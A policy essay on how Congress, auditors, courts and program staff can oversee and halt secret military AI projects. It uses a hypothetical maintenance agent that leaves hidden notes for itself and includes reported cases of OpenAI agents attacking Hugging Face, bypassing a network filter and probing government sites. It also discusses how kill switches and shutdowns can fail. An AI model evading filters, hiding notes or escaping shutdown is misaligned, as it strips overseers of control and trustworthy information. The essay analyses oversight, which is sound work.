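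The U.S. Senate text does not mention classified information or security clearances. It covers employers "engaged in commerce", so it would probably protect an engineer at a defense contractor but not a direct employee of the National Reconnaissance Office. It also protects only lawful disclosures, so it would not give staff a new way to report secret information. A contractor's engineer could report the agent to a cleared supervisor, but telling a member of Congress who had no access to the program would probably still be illegal. If she sued, the government could try to keep the logs out of court as state secrets.

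### Why the government restricts disclosure

One reason for the restrictions is that an employee sees only part of a program and may not know what a disclosure would reveal. The maintenance agent's logs might look harmless to an AI engineer, but a foreign intelligence service could use them to work out when a satellite ground station would be offline.

In 1998 the Justice Department objected to letting employees take classified information to Congress without approval, arguing that the Constitution gives the president control over access to national security secrets. Congress replied in the 1998 act that it has a "need to know" about allegations of wrongdoing in the executive branch. The procedure is a compromise in which the agency controls how an employee contacts the committees but is not supposed to decide whether she may contact them.

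Executive Order 14438 requires contractors to notify the White House of requests from Congress. The White House argues in the order that officials will share less with contractors if they fear leaks. In FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman calls the order "clearly unconstitutional". She adds that whistleblower law protects people who disclose misconduct to Congress, but does not protect a contractor from losing its contract for answering a congressional request.

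Restrictions can also cause the leaks they are meant to prevent. DeVine argues that employees who trust the official channels are more likely to use them, while those who don't may stay silent or disclose secrets outside them. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave classified documents to journalists in 2013 and said that the official channels offered contractors no protection. The 1998 procedure was open to him, but Congress did not specifically ban reprisals against intelligence contractors until 2018. Nobody can know whether an earlier ban would have changed his decision.

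The need for secrecy is a good reason to keep the agent's logs from the press, but a much weaker reason to make the engineer wait for directions before describing the problem to a committee's cleared staff, who are already bound to protect what she tells them.

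## What Congress, auditors and courts can review

Suppose the engineer's complaint about the maintenance agent reaches a congressional committee. The program's managers tell the committee that the notes are harmless and that they could stop the agent at any time. To find out who is right, the committee needs the agent's logs, someone who can interpret them and a way to make officials answer questions. Auditors and judges need the same things, but their powers differ.

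| Reviewer | What can start a review | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Armed services committees | The annual defense bill, a notice of a new program, a complaint or a news story | Documents and testimony, by subpoena |
| Appropriations committees | The yearly budget request | The same |
| Intelligence committees | A required notice of an intelligence activity, or a complaint | The same |
| GAO | A law, a committee's request or its own decision | Agency records, if necessary by suing |
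| Inspectors general | A complaint, an order from Congress or their own decision | Their agency's records, and outsiders' documents by subpoena |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Its own decision to examine a counterterrorism program | Agency records |
| Courts | A lawsuit by someone who can show harm | Evidence, unless the government proves it must stay secret |

### The committees

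The armed services committees write the defense bill and oversee the Department of Defense's programs. The appropriations committees decide how much money those programs receive, and the intelligence committees oversee the CIA, the NSA and the other spy agencies. A classified military AI project that handles intelligence may answer to all three.

A subpoena is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony, but enforcing one against the government is slow. If an official refuses to comply, the full House or Senate can hold him in contempt, and the Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute. The department has long held that officials who withhold information on the president's orders are immune from such prosecution, according to *Between A Rock And A Hard Place* (2026), a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight. A committee can also sue to enforce its subpoena. The House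 Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not answer its questions until June 2021.

Committees therefore get most of their information by bargaining. Officials need the committees' votes, so they usually cooperate, at least about programs the committees know to ask about. But they may resist even a specific request. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2020 required the president to let the defense committees read, though not keep, his classified memorandums on military cyber operations. The White House objected that the information might be privileged, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *White House Rebuffs Declassification, Disclosure Requirements*. Without such documents, a committee could not judge whether a military hacking agent had exceeded its authority.

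### Military programs and covert action

Covert action is activity meant to influence events abroad while hiding the American government's role. The legal definition excludes traditional military activities, so building an AI model in a secret defense laboratory is not covert action. A CIA operation that used AI agents to spread messages abroad under false identities probably would be covert action.

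The president must approve each covert action in a written finding and normally has to notify both intelligence committees before it begins. A 1980 law lets the president notify only the "Gang of Eight" if he determines that extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests require it. The eight are the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chairs and ranking minority members of the two intelligence committees.

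The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) sets out the conditions for telling only eight members of Congress about a covert action. The president must give his reasons in writing. Within 180 days, he must either give all members of the intelligence committees access to the finding or explain to them why he still cannot. He must also tell the eight about significant changes, and when deciding whether a change is significant, he must consider whether it expands authority over "research, development, or operations". Putting an AI agent in charge of decisions that officers used to make could count as a significant change.

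None of the eight can veto a covert action, but they can object in private, and an administration might hesitate to go ahead without their support. In 1980 the law's sponsors expected the eight to decide when the full committees should hear about an operation, but the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the committees' rules had ever explained how the eight would do this.

Notice of a waived special access program goes instead to leaders of the defense committees and a few of their staff. That group may include no one from the Gang of Eight. If the CIA and the military both used a secret AI system, each group might know about only one of the two uses.

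### The surveillance program after 2001

The best-documented case of limited notice to Congress is a surveillance program that President George W. Bush secretly authorized in October 2001. The NSA intercepted, without warrants, the international calls and emails of people inside the United States whom it suspected of ties to al-Qaeda. The administration first told only the four leaders of the two congressional intelligence committees, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*.

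Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, learned of the program at a briefing on July 17, 2003. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand the same day and kept a copy of the letter. Media Matters (2006) quotes a passage in which Rockefeller said he was "neither a technician, nor an attorney". Because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities".

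The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005, and Bush pointed out that his administration had briefed members of Congress. Rockefeller then released the letter. In a statement reprinted in AMERICAblog's *Bush lied during his press conference* (2005), he said the administration had never given the members it briefed a chance to approve or disapprove. It had also forbidden them to discuss the program with colleagues, including others on the intelligence committees.

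Republicans doubted his sincerity. Pat Roberts, who chaired the committee, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying* that he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years. Cheney later suggested that Rockefeller had written the letter to protect himself, according to The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*. Sincere concern and self-protection are both possible motives. But Rockefeller wrote the letter on the day of the briefing, more than two years before the program became public, so he did not invent his concern afterward.

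Other members remembered hearing very little. In CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*, former senator Bob Graham recalled a "fairly mechanical" briefing about changes in surveillance, with nothing about spying on individuals in the United States. Tom Daschle and Harry Reid, who each led the Senate's Democrats, said officials had left out important details. They had a political reason to distance themselves from the program, but when members can't take notes or bring staff, nobody can later check what officials told them.

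The limited notice may also have been unlawful. A January 2006 Congressional Research Service memo called it "inconsistent with the law", according to JURIST's *Limited domestic spying briefings "inconsistent with the law"* (2006). The law requires the government to keep the full intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities other than covert action, and intercepting calls is ordinarily intelligence collection. Pete Hoekstra, the Republican chairman of the House committee, replied that the law did not require the administration to inform every member, the Federation of American Scientists reported. If so, it is hard to see why Congress needed a special exception for covert action. In 2009 Dennis Blair, the new Director of National Intelligence, told senators that the program had not been covert action.

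The first major correction came from inside the executive branch. John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, had written the early legal opinions with almost no review. Two colleagues who gained access in 2003 found that his opinions did not accurately describe everything the NSA was doing. In March 2004 several senior officials prepared to resign over the program, and Bush changed it. Unlike Rockefeller, those lawyers had the documents, the training to understand them and permission to discuss them with each other.

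### Why AI makes Rockefeller's problem harder

Rockefeller could at least state the question he needed help with, which was whether the NSA could lawfully collect these communications without a warrant. A committee leader who hears about the maintenance agent may not know what to ask. The important facts are how often the agent leaves its notes, what triggers them and whether deleting them works. The program's staff may not know these facts either, so even an honest briefing could be wrong.

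A senator would learn little from watching a demonstration. If the agent leaves notes in 1.5 percent of runs, a senator who watched 20 runs would have a 74 percent chance of seeing none. To learn more, she would need someone to design a test, run it hundreds of times and look for odd results. Few committee staff have access to a waived program, and those who do are unlikely to be able to do that work.

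AI systems also change faster than legal opinions. A team that retrains its model every month could replace it six times before the 180-day deadline for explaining a covert action to the full committees. The eight leaders would have judged a model no longer in use, and they would hear about its replacements only if officials considered the changes significant.

The department also uses AI to draft reports to Congress. This can save time on routine reports, and officials remain responsible for what they send. But a chatbot could leave out an anomaly that seems minor or turn a tentative finding into a confident one. AI formatting had already made the false report about the Chinese ship look official. Another copy of an agent's model could even draft the report on that agent's faults. Committees can guard against these risks by asking for the logs and test results behind a report, and for the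 name of the person who checked it.

### How much expertise committees need

Rockefeller's letter gives some support to Patel's doubt that members of Congress could evaluate technical information. But committees have changed or ended secret programs before. In December 1975, days after The New York Times described the CIA's secret support of armed groups in Angola, the Senate voted to cut off funding for it, and the ban became law early the next year. Senators did not need technical training to decide against joining the war there.

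In 2004 Rockefeller and other Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee objected to a classified program, which newspapers identified as a satellite designed to be hard to detect. The committee had voted to end the program, but other committees kept it going. According to press reports, the Director of National Intelligence canceled it in 2007. Rockefeller was still not a technician, but unlike in 2003, he could work with colleagues and cleared staff who had studied the program's cost and usefulness over several budgets.

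Rockefeller's 2003 letter mentioned another example, Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. Congress shut it down that year (Daily Kos, 2005). The project's existence was public, so outside engineers and lawyers could explain its problems to Congress. Some of the research reportedly continued in the classified budget after the shutdown.

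These cases suggest that committees can get expertise when they have staff, time and freedom to talk to each other. Limited notice takes all three away. But members in these cases were judging cost, privacy or foreign policy, all familiar subjects in Congress. There appears to be no public case of a committee changing a secret program because a system behaved in ways its builders could not explain. A committee would need staff who can test a model to do that, and AI companies are trying to hire the same people.

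Congress also does not always act on what its committees know. Before 2013 the intelligence committees knew that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, and some members had warned in vague terms that the public would be shocked. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it.

### Auditors and inspectors general

GAO has nearly 3,000 employees and works for Congress, which makes it the largest source of technical help that committees have. By law, agencies must give it the records it needs, and it can sue an agency that refuses. But it cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A directive from the Director of National Intelligence also generally keeps GAO from reviewing core intelligence work, such as collection and analysis.

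The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has wider access to military programs, and its October 2026 audit covered AI projects across the Department of Defense. For waived special access programs, however, officials decide which auditors to admit. GAO cannot order an agency to fix anything. It makes recommendations and later reports whether the agency has carried them out. This works poorly when the report is secret and few members of Congress may read it.

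An inspector general is usually closer to the problem, with cleared staff already inside the department. The office can open an inquiry without waiting for Congress and has a legal right to the agency's records. Its main weaknesses are that its leader depends on the president and that it may gain access to a program late. The NSA's inspector general did not learn of the surveillance program until 2002, months after it began.

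In 2008, Congress ordered a full review of President Bush's warrantless surveillance program. The inspectors general of the Justice Department, the Department of Defense, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence conducted it jointly (Inspectors General, 2009). They found that the program had received too little legal review at the start and that its effectiveness was unclear, according to a New York Times summary in the Office of Speaker Emerita Pelosi's *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009).

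The five offices interviewed more than 200 people. But Yoo, former attorney general John Ashcroft, former CIA director George Tenet and Cheney's aide David Addington refused to talk to them, according to Democracy Now!'s *Gov’t Report* (2009). Most inspectors general can subpoena documents but cannot make former officials testify. This limit would matter for AI because engineers often move between government and industry, and the person who trained a model may have left by the time anyone investigates it.

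The review was thorough, but it appeared almost eight years after the program began. According to the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG), the public saw parts of the classified version only after The New York Times sued for it.

An inspector general also needs some protection from the officials under review. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

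### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a small independent agency that checks whether counterterrorism programs protect people's rights. Its five members can read classified records and interview officials. To get documents from a company, the board has to ask the attorney general to issue a subpoena.

In 2014 the board studied the NSA's collection of phone records and found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Its public report gave members of Congress technical and legal arguments they could repeat openly, and Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. But the board began the study only after Snowden's leak.

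Most military AI projects fall outside the mandate of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The board could examine a model that searched Americans' messages for terrorists, but not one that sorted maintenance records or flew a drone. A 2015 law also denies it access to information about covert action. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it with one member, two fewer than it needs to take most official actions.

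### Courts and the state secrets privilege

A judge cannot open an inquiry into a secret AI project just because it looks dangerous. Someone must sue and show that the project harmed them, which is difficult because they may not know it exists. The government can then claim the state secrets privilege, a rule that lets it keep evidence out of court if disclosure would endanger national security.

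The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in 1953, in a case about a B-29 bomber that crashed in Georgia in 1948 while carrying secret equipment. The widows of three civilian engineers killed in the crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The Air Force later declassified the report, which contained little about the secret equipment but showed that the Air Force had failed to install heat shields meant to prevent engine fires. An appeals court declined to reopen the case in 2005 because officials could have honestly feared revealing how the aircraft worked.

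The case shows how a claim of secrecy can hide an ordinary safety failure even if nobody lies. The same could happen with an AI system, whose logs may contain real secrets alongside evidence that staff ignored a warning. A judge who accepts the claim without reading the logs would miss both.

Secrecy also defeated a major court challenge to the surveillance program. In 2006 a federal judge in Detroit ruled the program unconstitutional. An appeals court threw out the case a year later because the lawyers and journalists who had sued could not prove that the NSA had intercepted their own communications, and any such proof was a state secret.

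Courts can do much more when a law gives them a continuing role. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, supervised the collection of phone records that had begun under Bush's program. The court required the NSA to have a specific reason to suspect a phone number before searching the records for it. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers told the court that the NSA had been breaking this rule every day for more than two years through an automated system. The system compared new phone records with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the court's standard.

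The NSA explained that nobody at the agency had a complete technical understanding of the system. Judge Reggie Walton responded by making the NSA seek permission for each search, except in emergencies, and kept that restriction in place for months.

This is one of the closest public parallels to the engineer's problem, though it did not involve AI. An automated system in a secret program exceeded its authorized scope, and the program's own staff did not fully understand the system. The judge could act because the NSA needed his court's approval to keep collecting, but he still depended on the government to report its own violation. No court has a similar role in supervising military AI.

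### Executive Order 14438

A committee that doubts the department's account of an AI system could ask the company that supplied the model. Executive Order 14438, which Trump signed on November 20, 2026, makes this harder. It requires contractors and subcontractors to immediately tell the White House and their contracting agency about any congressional request concerning their work or communications with the executive branch. They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials have determined are protected by executive privilege. Agencies must consider punishing those that disobey, including by ending their contracts or barring them from new ones.

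The order would cover the companies that run AI on classified networks. If a committee asked one of them whether it had seen its model leave notes for itself during training, the White House would learn of the question before the company answered. Training results are company records, so most would probably not be privileged. But the order sets no deadline for officials to decide whether they are, and a company with a large contract at stake may prefer to wait for that decision.

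The White House justifies the order by citing the fear of leaks and accusing some congressional leaders of harassing companies. According to FedScoop, the order also warns that agencies might have to do more of the work themselves if they share less with contractors. Holland & Knight notes that earlier administrations also expected contractors to consult them before answering Congress, but without an order threatening punishment.

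The main legal objection is that a president cannot excuse a company from a valid subpoena. Executive privilege belongs to the government, and courts have held that it is not absolute. A federal appeals court upheld the contempt conviction of Peter Navarro, a former Trump adviser, and ruled that believing the privilege applied did not justify ignoring a subpoena. The Justice Department's opinions that shield officials from contempt do not mention contractors. Crowell & Moring's *New Executive Order* (2026) adds that the executive order does not expressly protect a company that Congress holds in contempt.

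The order is also broad. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) notes that the order does not distinguish a subpoena from an informal question from committee staff, and does not mention the legal protections for contractors' employees who report wrongdoing. In August the Justice Department had concluded that the privilege could cover some communications with the president's private advisers, but the order covers every contractor, including those that have never advised him.

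As of early December, there appeared to be no public lawsuit against the order, and the White House budget office did not appear to have published the guidance it must write. Taft's *Executive Order 14438 Creates New Notice And Coordination Requirements For Congressional Requests* (2026) confirms that the order took effect at once, without implementing regulations. Oracle, one of the eight companies with an agreement to work on classified networks, could provide an early test of the order. Its co-founder, Larry Ellison, was due to testify to Congress on December 10, though about veterans' health records.

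### What the new Congress can change

Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027. Their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, call hearings and decide which programs to examine. The White House has dismissed letters from senior Democrats, arguing that they do not yet speak for a committee, but that argument will no longer hold in January. Reed, Warner and Coons, who complained in September about weak governance of AI, were then the senior Democrats on the Senate panels for armed services, intelligence and defense spending, so they would normally be in line to lead those panels.

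Secret military AI will have to compete with other subjects for lawmakers' attention. *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026) lists planned investigations into donations for White House construction, political interference at the Justice Department and deals with drug companies. The list does not include secret military AI, which is also poorly suited to public hearings.

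The new majority also cannot change who controls classified information. The executive branch will still grant clearances, decide which programs to exempt from normal reporting and choose whether to prosecute contempt. Trump can veto a bill that would force him to share more, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The parties will swap roles in the Gang of Eight, but the group will not grow. Co-Equal, a group that studies congressional oversight, found that Trump's first administration often frustrated committees by withholding documents, limiting testimony and refusing to answer GAO.

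GAO may have a new leader by then. An acting head has run it since December 2025, and Trump has nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, for a 15-year term. GAO has repeatedly found the budget office's spending freezes unlawful, according to the Associated Press report *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'* on WFTV. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’* reports that Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, told Ueland the budget office had refused to cooperate with GAO's audits. Ueland promised to be nonpartisan.

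A Senate committee approved Eric Ueland's nomination to lead the Government Accountability Office (GAO) by 8 votes to 7 on December 1. The White House had bypassed the 10-member commission that normally proposes candidates. In a letter described in FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*, 540 former GAO employees warn that even strong evidence becomes easy to dismiss if one party regards the agency's leader as partisan. That danger is greater for audits of secret programs, because most members of Congress cannot check the evidence themselves and have to trust the auditor.

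*Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, is keeping Ueland out of a group vote on nominees. This may slow his confirmation, but the Senate could still vote on him separately. If the Senate confirms him before January 3, the new majority could not remove him by itself. Removing him would require either impeachment, with a two-thirds Senate vote to convict, or a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

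## Who can halt a secret project, and how

A congressional committee cannot switch off the maintenance agent, even if it reads the agent's logs and decides that the program's managers are wrong. It can question officials, write to the Secretary of Defense and vote on next year's funding. Inspectors general and GAO auditors can recommend a halt but not order one. Most of the people who could stop the agent immediately work inside the program or command it, and which of them has the authority depends on what needs to be stopped.

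### Four things people call a halt

| Kind of halt | Who may order it | Authority | Speed | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a running system | Operator, commander or network administrator | Operating procedures and the chain of command | Seconds to hours | Other copies, and instructions the system has already sent |
| Suspend tests or training | Program manager, test director or their superiors | Control of the project or the test site | Usually the same day | Versions already in use |
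| Suspend a contract | Contracting officer | A stop-work clause | When the written order arrives | The government's own copies, and other contractors |
| End a program | Secretary, President or Congress | Statute, the Constitution or control of money | Days to more than a year | Archived models, and copies in other programs |

An operator can usually end an agent's session in seconds. Companies now sell tools for this, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's whole account, and also blocks the credentials the agent needs. The maker claims that the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it, which buyers should want to see tested independently.

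Ending the session may not end its effects. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system, which may still pay. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August that an emergency stop may also have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines that run their models. If the maintenance agent had already ordered spare parts through a supply program, somebody would have to find and cancel those orders separately.

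On a classified network, the department's own staff would have to do all this, because a supplier like Anthropic has no access to the installed model. Systems on the department's networks also need an authorization to operate. The official who grants it can withdraw it over a security risk, even if the program's managers object.

Suspending training or tests does not stop existing versions from running. If a manager pauses work on the next version of the maintenance agent, the current version will keep sorting records.

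A contracting officer, the official who signs and manages a government contract, can order a contractor to stop work. Under the standard federal clause, a written order can halt all or part of the work for 90 days, or longer if both sides agree. Before the period ends, the officer must cancel the order or terminate the work. The government may have to pay for the delay. Not every AI deal contains this clause. The Defense Department's 2025 prototype agreement with OpenAI was an "other transaction", a flexible arrangement outside the normal purchasing rules, so any right to stop work depends on its terms.

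A stop-work order also applies to the company, not to the model. If the government kept running its installed copy of the maintenance agent during those 90 days, the agent would keep leaving its notes even though the supplier's engineers had stopped work.

The Secretary of Defense has legal authority over the whole department and can order any of the four halts, as can the President. Their orders do not always take effect quickly. Trump's February order against Anthropic gave some agencies up to six months to comply because people were using the company's technology for daily work.

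An export-control order is quicker, but it can shut down more than it targets. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check all its users' nationalities, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that no coherent legal standard governs when the government should use this power. Because the order concerned foreign users, it presumably would not have affected a copy inside the Defense Department.

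Congress controls funding because the Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation. But research funds normally stay available for new commitments for two years, so a program can often continue for months after lawmakers refuse its next budget. Congress can act faster by passing a law that bans spending on a named activity, as it did over Angola, though the President can veto the bill. A funding ban needs broad wording, or the work may continue under another name, as parts of Total Information Awareness reportedly did.

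### What makes a halt effective

Colgan, a political scientist at Brown University, and three coauthors examine in detail how attempts to stop an AI system could fail. Their paper, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes six escalating responses: detecting the problem, voluntarily disconnecting the system or revoking its credentials, shutting down the model, closing the facility, forcing network companies to disconnect it, and cutting the electricity.

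Each step has a weakness. An agent may hold credentials nobody knows about, or copies of it may be running on machines its developer does not control. Cutting power is the least precise step, and backup generators can make it ineffective. In two recent events, on-site power kept data centers running after they lost their connection to the grid. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials can currently cut power to a runaway system both quickly and lawfully.

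The legal obstacles to shutting down an AI system would be smaller on a military base than at the commercial data centers that have been studied, because a commander can order a building evacuated and its machines unplugged. But the technical obstacle would be larger, since engineers design important military sites to keep working after an enemy attacks the grid.

An order to "halt" is not enough on its own. According to *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), anyone giving a useful order first needs to know where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to check that it worked. In a special access program, the people who know where the agent is running and those who control the network may be in different compartments.

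A team can settle much of this beforehand, starting with what will trigger a halt. Suppose a pause costs C, an uncontrolled agent would do damage L, and the pause would prevent that damage. Pausing is worthwhile if the probability p of that damage satisfies

p × L > C, or p > C/L

If a day's pause costs $1 million and the damage would be $500 million, the team should pause the agent whenever the probability of that damage is above 0.2 percent. The engineer can therefore justify stopping the agent for a day if she cannot rule out a small chance that its notes are dangerous, even if she cannot show that they are. Nobody can estimate the probability or the damage precisely for a new kind of failure, which is a reason to agree on observable triggers for a pause, such as the agent writing to a folder after staff have blocked it from another.

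The same inequality explains why it matters who decides whether to halt a project. A program manager bears all the consequences of a missed deadline but only a fraction of the damage to other programs, so he will wait for stronger evidence than the department should want. American missile ranges deal with this by giving the decision to range safety officers, who do not work for the launch program. If a rocket crosses a boundary set before launch, they destroy it, however much it cost. On some newer rockets, an onboard system does this automatically.

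The person who decides then needs a list of every copy of the agent and every system that depends on it. Suppose the agent runs in 40 places and each has a 95 percent chance of being on the list. The chance that the list is complete is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent, and on average two copies would keep running. The list should include dependent systems because they can be a source of resistance. If a base cannot repair its aircraft without the agent, its commander will fight the halt.

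Finally, the team needs a test for restarting, or the halt will end when a senior official loses patience. Checking that the agent has stopped leaving notes is too weak a test, because an agent that still left them in 1.5 percent of runs would have about a 5 percent chance of completing 200 runs without any. The team should also be able to say what it changed, and someone other than the manager who wants the agent back should judge the result. The Senate committee's draft defense bill would require a means of terminating a system, but public accounts of it mention no restart test.

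### Stop-work authority at nuclear sites

Junior staff at some secret American workplaces can already order a halt. A Department of Energy safety rule covers the contractors that run its nuclear sites, including the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. It gives workers the right to stop work without reprisal when they discover imminent danger or another serious hazard. They must use this right responsibly and follow the site's procedures, but they do not need a manager's agreement first.

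The engineer has no such authority. She can report the agent and wait up to 28 days for her complaint to reach Congress, while the agent keeps working. With a nuclear worker's authority, she could stop it on the first afternoon and argue about it afterwards. The time lost to false alarms would be tolerable. If each of 20 people on a team stopped the work for half a day once a year without good reason, the team would lose ten working days, or about 4 percent of its working year.

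The rule works only if workers recognize a hazard. In August 2011, technicians at Los Alamos National Laboratory placed eight plutonium rods close together to photograph them, which could have set off a lethal burst of radiation. Nobody in the room stopped the work. When a supervisor noticed, the staff moved the rods apart by hand, although the safe response was to leave first. In June 2013, the laboratory's director halted most operations in the plutonium building because of wider weaknesses in its safety program, and restarting them all took years. The closure shows that a halt can disrupt work for a long time, but it came after years in which smaller corrections had failed.

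Nuclear staff can see two pieces of plutonium and have agreed limits on how close together the pieces may be. An AI hazard is harder to see, and an AI team would have to write its own list of warning signs. The Department of Energy's rule, as written, would not cover the agent, because the rule protects workers from harm on the job and a note in a shared folder does not injure them.

### Stuxnet

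Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged equipment at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-known case of officials debating whether to halt a secret program that had spread too far. It was not AI, and its builders understood it much better than anyone understands a modern AI agent.

A Belarusian security company identified Stuxnet in June 2010. By late September, the American company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60 percent of them in Iran and the rest in other countries. The oil company Chevron later said that it had found the software on its network and suffered no damage. Symantec also found that the builders had set the copies in advance to stop spreading on June 24, 2012, two years after the public discovery.

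The account of what officials did comes from David Sanger of The New York Times, whose June 2012 article and book drew on interviews with unnamed current and former officials. According to Sanger, the United States and Israel built the software in a secret program called Olympic Games. In the summer of 2010, General James Cartwright and the leaders of the CIA told President Obama that the software had escaped. Some of them blamed a change they thought Israel had made to the code. Obama asked, "Should we shut this thing down?" His advisers replied that they did not know how much the Iranians had learned, and that the software was still doing damage. Obama decided to continue, and newer versions hit Natanz in the following weeks.

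Neither government has officially confirmed this. Cartwright pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to FBI agents who were investigating leaks to Sanger and another reporter, and Obama pardoned him. The case suggests that Sanger had well-placed sources, but it does not confirm the details of the meeting. Parts of the story also don't fully match the technical evidence. Symantec recovered no complete version newer than April 2010, though it found a fragment of what may have been a later one. Researchers traced early infections to Iranian companies outside Natanz, which makes it less certain that the software escaped from the plant.

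If Sanger's account is right, Obama could end the program but could not recall the copies already on other people's computers. He had to decide after the escape, on the advice of people running the operation, and both of the reasons Sanger gives for continuing concerned the attack on Iran, not the infected computers elsewhere. Continuing may still have been the right choice, since the stray copies did little known physical damage and stopping would not have removed them. A self-copying AI agent that could adapt to its surroundings might do more harm.

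### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI has halted its own work several times since its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Axios reported that on August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, says the company also held back its largest planned training run until August 28.

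OpenAI's September pause was wider. The Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI stopped that run. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. On September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

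| Halt | Trigger | Scope | Duration | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August pause | Followed the attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning aimed at deploying its latest models | Two weeks | No public test apparent |
| Hold on the largest run | Followed the same attack | One planned training run | Until August 28 | No public test apparent |
| September pause | An agent evading a network filter, or agents probing government sites | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Open-ended | OpenAI's confidence that it had added enough safeguards |
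| GPT-6.1 Astra | Failure to stay reliably within its authorized scope in internal tests | One public release | Open-ended | No public test apparent |

These halts slowed OpenAI in a fierce commercial race, so they are decent evidence that a developer will sometimes stop. The shelved release is the most encouraging, because OpenAI acted on internal tests before the public had the model. The training pauses came only after agents had reached systems outside the company. OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart. By December, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing GPT-6.2 Astra in a hacking exercise, which suggests that the September pause had ended or narrowed, but outsiders cannot tell which safeguards OpenAI had considered sufficient.

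OpenAI wants to automate some of these decisions. In early September, it described automated alerts that staff have 30 minutes to verify. That is fast for a committee, but an agent can send thousands of messages in that time. OpenAI said its end goal was "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

### What would differ in a military project

A secret military project would face less outside pressure to stop. Hugging Face could complain in public, reporters could follow the story, and California's attorney general could sue OpenAI over its testing practices, as he did on November 16. A special access program would rarely face public complaints, press coverage, or lawsuits.

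The military would also face a different pressure to continue. A company that pauses loses sales and perhaps its lead, while a unit that switches off a missile-defense system during an attack may lose lives, so shutting down is not necessarily safe. Automatic shutdown therefore suits a laboratory or a maintenance office better than a system in combat, which may need a simpler backup, such as manual control that handles fewer targets at a time.

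In some ways the military is better placed than a company to halt a project. It has no shareholders, and its people are used to obeying an order to stop. After an Osprey aircraft crashed off Japan in November 2023 and killed eight airmen, the services grounded their entire Osprey fleets for about three months, then let crews fly again with new restrictions. Commanders gave up the use of a valuable system for that time, and they knew where every aircraft was. But they were responding to a crash that nobody could hide or dispute. If an AI agent quietly reads files it shouldn't, commanders have no comparably obvious event to prompt a halt.

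Hegseth's rule that slow adoption is the greater danger would influence all these decisions. A manager who stops the agent for a week can be blamed for a delay that everyone sees, but if he lets it run, he will probably be blamed only if something goes badly wrong and somebody outside the program finds out.

### The dispute over shutdown controls

The July incidents started a public debate about whether the law should require an AI "kill switch". DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that lawmakers took the Hugging Face attack as a warning. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on the website of Lieu's office, argues that OpenAI's models operated unchecked on the internet for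 four days, and that a person who did the same would have committed a felony.

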